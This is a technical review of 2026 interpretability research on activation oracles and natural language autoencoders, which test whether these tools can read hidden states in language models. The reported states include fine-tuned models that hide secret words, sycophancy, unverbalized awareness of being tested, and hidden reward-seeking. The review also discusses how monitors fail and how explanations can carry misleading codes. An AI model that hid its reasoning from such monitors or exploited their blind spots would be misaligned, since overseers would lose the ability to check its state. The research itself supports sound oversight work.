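Five independent guesses among ten equally likely answers have a 41% chance of including the right one. The outputs are not really independent, but repeated guessing seems to explain the best Patchscopes results on the shuffled dataset, 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board games. An ordinary Llama 3 given no activations and the same number of attempts scored 0.19 on both.

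A verbalizer from a different model family is less likely to share the knowledge of the model it reads. Li and colleagues had little success with this approach: when Ministral read Llama 3's activations, the trained verbalizer scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six original types of question. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) later made it work by training an adapter to translate the activations into a form the other model could read. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 0.439 when a small Qwen model read Llama 3's activations, close to the 0.492 it scored when Llama 3 read its own.

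### Planted facts that oracles do recover

Karvonen and colleagues had more success with planted facts. Li and colleagues had not released their dataset, so Karvonen's team built its own version of the shuffled one, with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They trained every oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it to a copy fine-tuned on the biographies. The copy's input was again "My name is" followed by a name.

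On open-ended questions with three open models, an untrained verbalizer was about 5% accurate and the full oracle was 14% accurate. With Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but additional types of training data made no clear difference. Li and colleagues' trained verbalizer averaged 3.5% across the six shuffled attributes.

The oracles' broader training probably explains much of the gap. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B on LatentQA's questions alone, which is close to what Li and colleagues did, it performed poorly. Adding the other tasks, particularly predicting nearby words, improved it considerably.

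The two groups also read different layers. Karvonen and colleagues used the middle one, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over layers 1 to 15, which include very early layers, where oracles do much worse. Karvonen and colleagues also presented each biography as a reply to "Name:" and the person's name. This resembles the test input, so it may have made the target more likely to retrieve the facts. Neither group varied these choices one at a time across the two designs, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

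It is also unclear how much of the 14% came from the target's knowledge. Many attributes belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so a random guess would rarely be right, but some answers may have been more common. The untrained verbalizer's 5% is an imperfect estimate of chance, because training also teaches an oracle to give direct answers. A better control would use the same oracle on the original model with the same names, where any correct answers could only be guesses. Scoring the oracle against the unshuffled attributes, as Li and colleagues did, would show how often it still guessed from the name.

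A low score does not necessarily mean that the oracle reads badly, either. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly but only about 55% (chance is 50%) of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent these facts robustly. They did not test invented attributes, on which the earlier verbalizers had scored zero.

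Their experiments with planted secrets provide stronger evidence. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B were each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internal state. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle recovered 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But this instruction was in the prompt, written in a simple code called base64, so a verbalizer that reconstructed the prompt could in principle have decoded it by itself. The secret words were never in the input, and all 20 models received the same prompts, so reconstructing the prompt could not have revealed the word.

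## Same text, different internal state: tests of activation oracles in 2026

The 20 versions of Gemma with secret words were given the same prompts and differed only in their weights. Another way to separate a model's text from its internal state is to keep the weights fixed and change what comes before the text. The activation at a word depends on that word and all the words before it, so the same phrase has different activations after different openings.

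Suppose a model reads the same phrase after two different contexts, and an activation oracle receives only the activations at that phrase. An oracle that recovers the phrase and reasons from it will give the same answer both times. If the contexts change the model's internal state in a way that changes the correct answer, an oracle that reads that state should give different answers.

Both sets of activations in this test come unedited from real inputs, so the test avoids the unnatural combinations that swaps create, and the oracle has no edit to detect. However, the test offers less control, because a new context changes many things in the activation at once, including what it reveals about the earlier text. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles partly to predict the words before an activation, so an oracle might reconstruct some of the context and answer from that. Different answers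 therefore show only that the oracle used something beyond the shared phrase.

### Complete and incomplete problems

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran this test on the language model Qwen 3 32B. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only the floor area. They took 54 phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which could occur with either version. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

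| Problem the model read | Phrase whose activations the oracle received | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the model's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the model's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the reasoning on the complete problem | 57% |

The gap between the first two rows could reflect differences in the model's wording as well as its state, so it isn't enough to show that the oracle sometimes detects a missing fact. When the wording was identical, the gap vanished, and the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It also never identified what was missing.

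The oracle's answers evidently followed the words. It is less clear whether a better oracle could have avoided this, because the activations at a phrase like "That means we only need to" may barely encode that the problem is incomplete. Bauer and colleagues, who later reused the task, warn that it may be impossible for oracles. A probe trained on the same activations would help settle this.

Jakkli and colleagues tried two more tasks in which repeating nearby text should not help. In one, the model had to answer arithmetic problems without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer from the activations just before the answer. The oracle repeatedly predicted 10 and 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. For the longer problems, the model may not have computed the answer by that point, but that explanation is hard to believe for 1 + 1, where the oracle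 failed in the same way.

The other task was detecting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers chose moral dilemmas where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed the model's verdict but was never mentioned in its written reasoning. They scored the oracle by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5, and the oracle reached 0.60 when given activations from the whole response. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on the same examples used to train it. With only ten prompts of each kind, the oracle's true performance could be anywhere from chance to fairly good.

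### Why a model changes course

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider, typically with a word like "Wait". Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such moments, choosing most of them because the preceding text did not make the reason obvious, and asked the oracle why the model reconsidered. In one case, the model had just calculated −4,006 and was about to verify its last step. The oracle received only the activations at that number and the full stop after it.

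About 230 of the oracle's answers, or 10%, were both correct and specific. The researchers then gave the preceding text to an ordinary language model and discarded every case it could answer from that text alone. Around 100 cases remained, roughly 5% of all the oracle's answers.

This filter removes cases in which the text was sufficient, even if the oracle didn't rely on the text, so it may discard some genuine readings. It can also let lucky guesses through. An oracle that often suggests the model is doubting a calculation will sometimes be right about arithmetic. One could estimate how often guesses are right by chance by pairing each answer with a different moment and grading the mismatched pairs.

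Two simpler baselines also used text alone. A language model that saw only the words at the probed positions got none of 181 questions right. When it also saw the user's original problem, it got 51 right, so much of what the oracle got right could have come from knowing the problem.

Next, to change the model's reason for reconsidering, the researchers took cases that the oracle had explained correctly and put a different mistake into the earlier reasoning, keeping the probed words the same. Many edits failed because the model no longer reconsidered, or did so for an unrelated reason. In the 15 cases they kept, the oracle correctly updated its answer in 8, repeated its earlier answer in 5, and changed to a wrong answer in 2.

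All eight correct updates repeated a keyword from just before the probed words. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original text used the identity (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *a*² − *b*², and the oracle's answer mentioned algebraic identities. The edited text checked the last digit instead, and the oracle answered that the model was unsure of the result "beyond the last digit". The probed text, a full stop and "Wait,", was the same both times, but in the edited version the words "units digit" came shortly before it.

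The oracle did use the activations here, since nothing else it received had changed. It is unclear whether it found the model's reason for stopping or only a recent word. These will often be the same, because models tend to reconsider what they have just written. A sharper test would also keep the last few sentences fixed and put the mistake earlier in the text.

### Withholding the activations

A more drastic ablation gives the oracle no activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with Qwen models that censor topics sensitive to the Chinese government. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the same model, so its weights already encode the censored facts. The researchers asked it three questions about each of three topics and counted how often its answers identified censorship.

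| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle detected censorship in seven of nine cases without activations and in five with them. The researchers suggest that training on questions about hidden information had weakened the oracle's own censorship. Nine questions are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse, but because it can answer correctly without them, a correct answer about these topics is not evidence that it read the activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends testing without activations in all future evaluations.

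Like a text-only baseline, the check can't show that an oracle ignores activations when it has them. Another control supplies activations from an unrelated text, which keeps the oracle's input closer to its training inputs.

### Signals that the text did not show

The oracle also had some successes. Jakkli and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector for the concept of pirates to its activations. At a strength of 0.15, the model's reply to a question about its day still read almost normally, and a language model that saw only the reply detected no change. The oracle's output, however, described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". At a strength of 0.5, the model's reply also showed the pirate theme, with phrases such as "Ahoy, matey!"

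Here the text stayed nearly constant while the internal state changed, and the oracle responded to the state. The researchers had inserted a single concept, so the result shows that the oracle can detect an added direction, not that it can follow the model's reasoning. They suspect that fine-tuned models with secrets may be easy to read for a similar reason, if fine-tuning adds something like a constant vector to the activations.

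The other successes are modest. When the oracle had to choose among four reasons for a change of course, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the probed words, a difference of three questions out of 15. The oracle also predicted neighbouring words better than the text-only model did, especially earlier ones (an F1 score, which measures overlap with the right words, of 0.45 against 0.20). The activations must have supplied this extra information, although the information was itself text.

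Results from fine-tuned models are harder to explain by text inversion. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a different kind of verbalizer, whose descriptions must let a second model rebuild the original activation. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four models, one to hide the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The three versions of each model read identical text that contained none of these words, so recovering the text could not have produced a different answer for each version. The verbalizer's descriptions included the right word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

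It is unclear how far such successes extend to behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The model already had the behaviours tested, such as misreading a function because of its parameter names. The agent predicted no better with access to an oracle than it did from the transcript alone. The oracle's answers sometimes helped the agent, but they misled it about as much.

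### The case for a fairer test

Bauer and colleagues replied that some of the poor scores came from how researchers had used and graded the oracles. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the activations contain. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. For the AUC, they ranked cases by

score = logit("Yes") − logit("No"),

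where a logit is the number a model gives a word before converting it to a probability. Suppose two sycophantic cases score −1 and −2, and two honest ones score −3 and −4. All four answers are "No", so accuracy is 50%, yet the ranking is perfect and the AUC is 1.

Small changes in wording could also shift accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC stayed fairly stable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a similar precaution. The researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", repeated the question with the options reversed, and compared the logits for "evaluation" and "deployment".

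This is a good objection to fixed thresholds, and it might apply to the swimming pool result, since the oracle's scores could have moved between the two contexts without crossing the threshold. It is a weaker objection to the earlier sycophancy result, which was already an AUC, although if that AUC came from yes-or-no answers rather than logits, it would have the same weakness as accuracy. A high AUC also does not show where the signal comes from, because a readout could detect sycophancy from the argument in the model's written reasoning.

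The second objection was that the oracles had received too few activations. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to reconsider, the oracle's score rose steadily as they supplied more activations. They argue that the relevant information is spread over many words, which seems likely. However, Li and colleagues found that more activations also make the text easier to reconstruct, so a longer window gives the oracle a fairer test but makes it harder to rule out text inversion.

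Third, they suggested training oracles on better questions. They had a language model split a target's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions rewards an oracle less for recovering text. Still, the oracle is a copy of the target, so if it can recover the first part, it may be able to predict the second by continuing the reasoning itself.

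Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes versions of several of the tasks above and whose scores are adjusted for chance. Replacing only the LatentQA questions with the new ones raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding activations from five neighbouring layers, training on the target's own writing and a stronger injection raised it further, to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which partly addresses the complaint about vagueness.

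One AObench test, "Not Just Reading Tokens", makes the fixed-text design a standard measure. It gives the oracle activations from the same words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. The improved oracles did considerably better on it. But the answers only have to differ, so an oracle could pass by recovering earlier words or by fabricating a different answer for each activation. The test of complete and incomplete problems was stricter because it specified how the answer should change.

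Bauer and colleagues also tried rewarding oracles during training for changing their answers when the context changed, and for other qualities such as specificity. The oracles improved on some tests and got worse on others. This kind of reward creates the situation that worried the Alignment Research Center, in which training favours whatever passes the causal test.

### The same activations, a different oracle

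In the tests described so far, an oracle's failure could mean that the activations lacked the answer. The secret-word experiment by Bersia and Gaintseva shows that failure need not mean this, because different oracles read the same activations. The researchers used five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book) and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each word's model. One might expect the oracle trained on the "moon" model to read "moon" best.

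It was among the worst. Oracles trained on a model with a different word named the hidden word 71% of the time, about midway between the 94% and 35% reported earlier for the original model's oracle and for oracles trained on the same word. (When the researchers also trained the models to refuse to reveal their word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.)

One oracle could name the word almost every time, so the activations contained it. The models also used the word, since their hints depended on it. A null result from an oracle therefore does not show that information is missing from a model's activations or unused by the model.

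In a more direct test, Bersia and Gaintseva trained one model to hide two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", and gave its activations to several oracles. The table shows the average probability each oracle assigned to the two words when the model was giving hints.

| Oracle trained on | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| The "leaf" model | 0.011 | 0.239 |
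| The "moon" model | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Each specialised oracle was worst at its own word, although all three received the same activations.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same blind spot in other models. An oracle trained on a model with a preference for Italian food rarely detected that preference in related models, even when different training methods had produced it. An oracle trained on a model obsessed with submarines detected the food preference about as well as one trained on a neutral model. To explain this, they split the activation on a prompt *x* into an average and a deviation from it:

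*h*(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*).

The answers in an oracle's training data depend on what distinguishes each prompt from others, which is in δ(*x*), and never on μ. Training thus teaches the oracle to ignore μ, along with any trait that is present in every example. If this is right, the problem will be hardest to avoid for traits that arise early in a model's training, because there may be no earlier version of the model that lacks the trait and could be used to train an oracle.

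### Where the word gets lost

Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the failing oracles take in the hidden word but do not turn it into an answer. Their first evidence comes from probes on the oracles' own activations, which near the last layer identified the hidden word about 93% of the time when the models were giving hints (chance was 20%). But when they applied the oracle's output layer to activations at the same depth, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among possible words in the "leaf" oracle, compared with 3 in the oracle trained on the original model.

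The probe result is less convincing than it looks because the researchers averaged the oracle's activations over the words of its answer. If an oracle regularly gives the same wrong word for "leaf", a probe can learn that this word stands for "leaf". The probe was already about 98% accurate at layer 4. According to the paper, the target's activations entered the oracle only at layer 18, so a probe at layer 4 would have had little to read except the oracle's answer.

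The ablations are better evidence. Each oracle is the original Qwen with changes to its weights learned in training. The researchers removed these changes from six layers at a time and measured the probability the oracle gave to its own model's word. The table converts the relative effects of these removals into probabilities.

| Hidden word | Intact oracle | Changes removed from layers 0–5 | Layers 12–17 | Layers 18–23 | Layers 30–35 |
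|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Flag | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Leaf | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Moon | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Wave | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Removing the early changes left the oracle unable to answer. Removing those in layers 18 to 23 made the right word 1.5 to 3 times as likely, which suggests that the changes learned there were suppressing it. But the researchers tested each oracle only on the model that hid that oracle's word, so the "moon" oracle may have become more likely to answer "moon" whatever it was reading. Repeating the ablation with activations from the other four models would test this.

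The oracle's confidence does little to indicate when it is wrong in this way. On hints from the "leaf" model, the "leaf" oracle gave its first choice an average probability of 0.86 but "leaf" only 0.28. For the oracle trained on the original Qwen, the figures were 0.80 and 0.63. Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling ten answers and trusting the result only when most of them agree. On a secret-word task, this raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of the cases. The method is limited here because an oracle that strongly favours one wrong word will usually repeat it across samples.

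## Steering the network and checking its explanations in 2026

The question put to an activation oracle can suggest an answer regardless of what the activations contain. A natural language autoencoder uses no question. It pairs a verbalizer, which describes an activation in words, with a reconstructor, a second language model that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models.

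Both parts start as copies of the target network, which at first can do neither job. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After that, they trained both to minimise

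*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description of it and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or readable. The initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style keep it in ordinary English. The verbalizer could also score well through text inversion, and it sometimes quotes the input. But it can't reproduce the whole input, because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

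### Steering the network and reading the explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether the explanations could reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test when its output didn't mention one. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so the researchers tried to change it and checked whether the explanations changed too. This tests whether the explanations depend on the model's activations.

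The researchers made a steering vector by taking the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and subtracting its activations on a matched control prompt. They scaled the vector to a tenth of the average length of a middle-layer activation and added it at every layer while the model worked through six evaluations. Then they generated explanations at 50 random positions in each response. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if a grader found that any of its 50 explanations referred to a test.

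On all six evaluations, adding the vector raised the share of aware transcripts and subtracting it lowered that share. This held even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam questions on which the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

The researchers also rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, they turned an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just measured it in the lab. Awareness was never higher on the rewritten prompts than on the originals, though several of the differences were within noise.

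Steering is better evidence than rewriting the prompt because it leaves the prompt unchanged. A verbalizer that recovered the prompt and judged for itself whether it looked like a test would also respond to the rewriting. However, the added vector is present at the layer the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may just be describing the vector, as the oracle did when researchers added the concept of pirates. The steered model also writes a new response, which may sound more or less like an exam answer. Running the same response through the model with and without the vector would remove that difference.

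Šekrst and Geld (2026) also argue, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that the experiments show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, injected 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and gave the verbalizer activations from that layer or later ones. The verbalizer named the injected concept more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, even though it had been trained on layer 24. Rewarding it for accurate claims about the text made it less sensitive to injected concepts. This may be because the concept isn't in the text, so a description that mentions it looks false.

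Researchers can also edit the vector just before the verbalizer reads it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations as in a word analogy, such as Paris − France + Italy. At the word's own position, the verbalizers for four models named the target (here, Rome) 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word, so they were clearly responding to the vector. It is less clear whether the vector contained "Rome" or the verbalizer inferred it from "capital" and "Italy". Descriptions that mentioned neither added word named the target even more often (91% to 95%), so the verbalizer at least doesn't need to write out those words first.

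### Editing the explanation and steering with it

The second test runs from the answer to the network's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanations at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

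The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout one explanation, and also "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = *R*(*z*<sub>edited</sub>) − *R*(*z*). They then added it to the activation at the line break:

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme.

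Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the vector might just make that word more likely. To avoid this problem, a second experiment used a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the resulting difference vector, which produced odd numbers more often than a random vector did. They conclude that the explanation captures what the model believes about its situation.

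That result is fragile. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also suggest a weaker interpretation, in which the vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty.

This test is even weaker evidence of where the verbalizer got its answer, because the verbalizer plays almost no part in it. If the verbalizer had never found the planned rhyme and had guessed "rabbit" from "carrot" and "grab it", the researchers could still make the same edit, the reconstructor would produce the same vector, and the rhyme would change just as often. A description written by hand might work too. The test shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the network.

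### Deleting claims and rebuilding the activation

In the third test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. This examines the link from the answer back to the activation. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims and checked them against the input text. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones.

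These are averages, and the results for individual texts were noisy. The researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims. Every claim in the experiment was about the input text, so the results don't cover claims about what the model was thinking.

Deletion also can't distinguish a lucky guess from a correct reading, because both help the reconstructor equally. The table shows the result each test would give in the rhyme example if every edit worked perfectly.

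| Test | Verbalizer reads the planned rhyme | Verbalizer guesses from the first line |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the planned rhyme to "mouse" and read the explanation | Explanation changes to "mouse" | Explanation still has "rabbit" |
| Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and steer | Rhyme changes | Rhyme changes |
| Delete "rabbit" from the explanation and reconstruct | Reconstruction gets worse | Reconstruction gets worse |

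Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The test used a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B and the score

*r* = (cos(*R*(*z*), *h*) − *f*) / (1 − *f*),

where *f* is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. The explanations scored 0.84, which is well above the chance level of 0. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when Dingeto made them false.

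This is a lower bound, because the score isn't very sensitive. In a related control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But probes also recovered specific facts from these activations only about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many of the details were probably not in the activation and came from the verbalizer.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites the clearest evidence that explanations can reconstruct an activation well even when they are mostly false. Researchers trained an autoencoder for the same Qwen model, but asked Claude to make the initial summaries false. The finished autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, meaning untrue of the text. One trained normally explained 70%, with 92.4% of its statements implausible. Both tended to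 quote the last word of the input correctly, which may be enough to recover much of the activation. A version trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 67%.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from an explanation. For example, if a verbalizer swaps the words "dog" and "cat" and the reconstructor swaps them back, the reconstructions are as good as before, but the explanations mislead readers.

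Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on artificial data, where the true content of every activation was known. The reconstructor relied on false wording. When Dingeto replaced it with a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely hurt reconstruction. This is evidence against codes hidden in spelling or word order, but the cat and dog code could survive translation because "chien" still means "dog".

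### What a verbalizer can add to one activation

One could also ask the model directly whether a transcript came from a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model might then combine clues it had not combined while writing the transcript. They speculate that the verbalizer is less able to make its own inferences because it sees only a single activation, though they acknowledge that it could in principle infer things the activation does not encode.

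The speculation is partly right. Li and colleagues found that a single activation gives only a poor reconstruction of the text, so a verbalizer given just one will have trouble combining details from different parts of a long text. But many inferences require only the general subject. One explanation that the grader counted as aware contained the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", a reference to a well-known coding benchmark. The model may have recognised the benchmark, or the verbalizer may have inferred it from a rough impression of the task.

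The initial training encourages the second possibility. Claude wrote the summaries by reading a text and inferring what a model would be thinking, and the verbalizer learned to imitate them. Dingeto's experiment also suggests that when an activation lacks the details, the verbalizer tends to make them up. The verbalizer receives only one activation, which limits how much it can get right but doesn't prevent it from adding details that the activation lacks.

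More training may not help. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to predict a single activation, although many activations may fit the same explanation. Chen instead modelled the whole distribution of activations that fit, which kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims in three model families.

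Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction checks the wrong part of an explanation. In their hypothetical example, the explanation is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, which may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild it. The second part describes what the state does, but replacing it with a false claim would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

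Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, tested claims about whether a user's stated opinion had changed the model's answer, and checked whether it had by running the model again without the opinion. Adding a true claim to 200 explanations helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one, and both did worse than an unrelated sentence. Such claims may not have appeared in the reconstructor's training data, so this result doesn't show that the activations lacked the information. Linear probes usually found more of it than the explanations conveyed. When the influence was a survey of what most people chose, a probe reached an AUC of 0.86 on one model, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that read the explanations.

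Denamganaï found a similar result for hints in multiple-choice questions. A linear probe could detect whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the verbalizer's explanations never mentioned the hint. The verbalizer omitted information that the activation contained, which is the opposite of inferring too much.

Šekrst and Geld propose editing the clause about what a state does, then reconstructing the state from both versions of the explanation. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the clause. If it does change, researchers can steer the network with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. This would improve on reconstruction alone, but it has the same limitation as the rhyme experiment, because a clause that the verbalizer guessed correctly would still pass.

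### Asking a model about a planted state

In concept injection, the network being steered is also the one that reports on its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected concepts into Claude models. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activation on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

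Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

1. Accuracy: the model's description of its state is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state did.
3. Internality: the model does not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state, and is not merely more likely to say the word.

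A trial counted as a success if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 random words, at the best layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network) and the best injection strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

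To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not say yes any more often. Requiring the model to report the thought before naming it addresses internality, because the model has not yet written anything from which it could infer the concept. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth criterion is only indirect.

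Detection may still have a simpler cause. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald on the possibility that a steered model assigns the prompt a low probability and therefore reports that something is wrong. The model would be drawing a conclusion from the text instead of reading its own state. Such a model could detect an injection without identifying the concept, so it makes sense to score detection and identification separately, as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) does for open models. Lindsey's results with random vectors hint at the same difference. At a high strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it claimed to notice followed no discernible pattern.

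## When the network never worked out the answer itself

When researchers inject a concept, they know what a correct report should contain. A correct report is harder to define when a network holds all the information needed to answer a question but has never combined it.

Suppose a network monitors a water pump. Its middle layer stores a bit *p*, which is 1 if the pump is running, and a bit *q*, which is 1 if the valve is open. Later layers use *p* to control one warning light and *q* to control another. No part of the network stores or uses "*p* and *q*". Someone trains a readout on the activation (*p*, *q*) to answer whether the pump is running and the valve is open.

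A linear probe can do this by adding the two bits and answering "yes" if the total is more than 1.5. Keeping the probe linear therefore doesn't prevent this inference, although it does prevent the probe from computing the XOR of two bits.

### A swap that works and a swap that cannot be made

On the input (1, 1), the readout answers "yes". If we copy *p* from a run in which the pump is off, the activation becomes (0, 1), the pump's light changes, and the readout correctly answers "no". Copying *q* works just as well. Ordinary inputs also produce these edited activations, so hidden pathways cannot explain the result.

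The readout depends on variables that the network uses, but the network never combined the two bits, so the readout has to combine them. A readout can therefore pass a test of dependence even when it computes the answer itself.

For comparison, a second hypothetical network has a third light that comes on only when both bits are 1, and it stores *c* = *p* AND *q* next to the two bits. The table shows the answers from three readouts after edits to the run on (1, 1). Each edit comes after the second network has calculated *c*.

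| Edit | First network, readout combines *p* and *q* | Second network, readout reports *c* | Second network, readout combines *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy *p* = 0 | no | yes | no |
| Copy *q* = 0 | no | yes | no |
| Copy *c* = 0 | impossible | no | yes |

In the second network, copying *c* distinguishes the readout that reports the conjunction from the one that computes it. The first network has no site for an interchange intervention on the conjunction, so the only way to make "*p* and *q*" false is to change *p* or *q*.

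In an intermediate case, the network computes the answer only after the layer being read. The small network on which Geiger and colleagues demonstrated distributed alignment search stores two bits in its middle layer and outputs their AND. A readout of the middle layer that gives the AND also has to compute it from the two bits.

### Facts that language models do not combine

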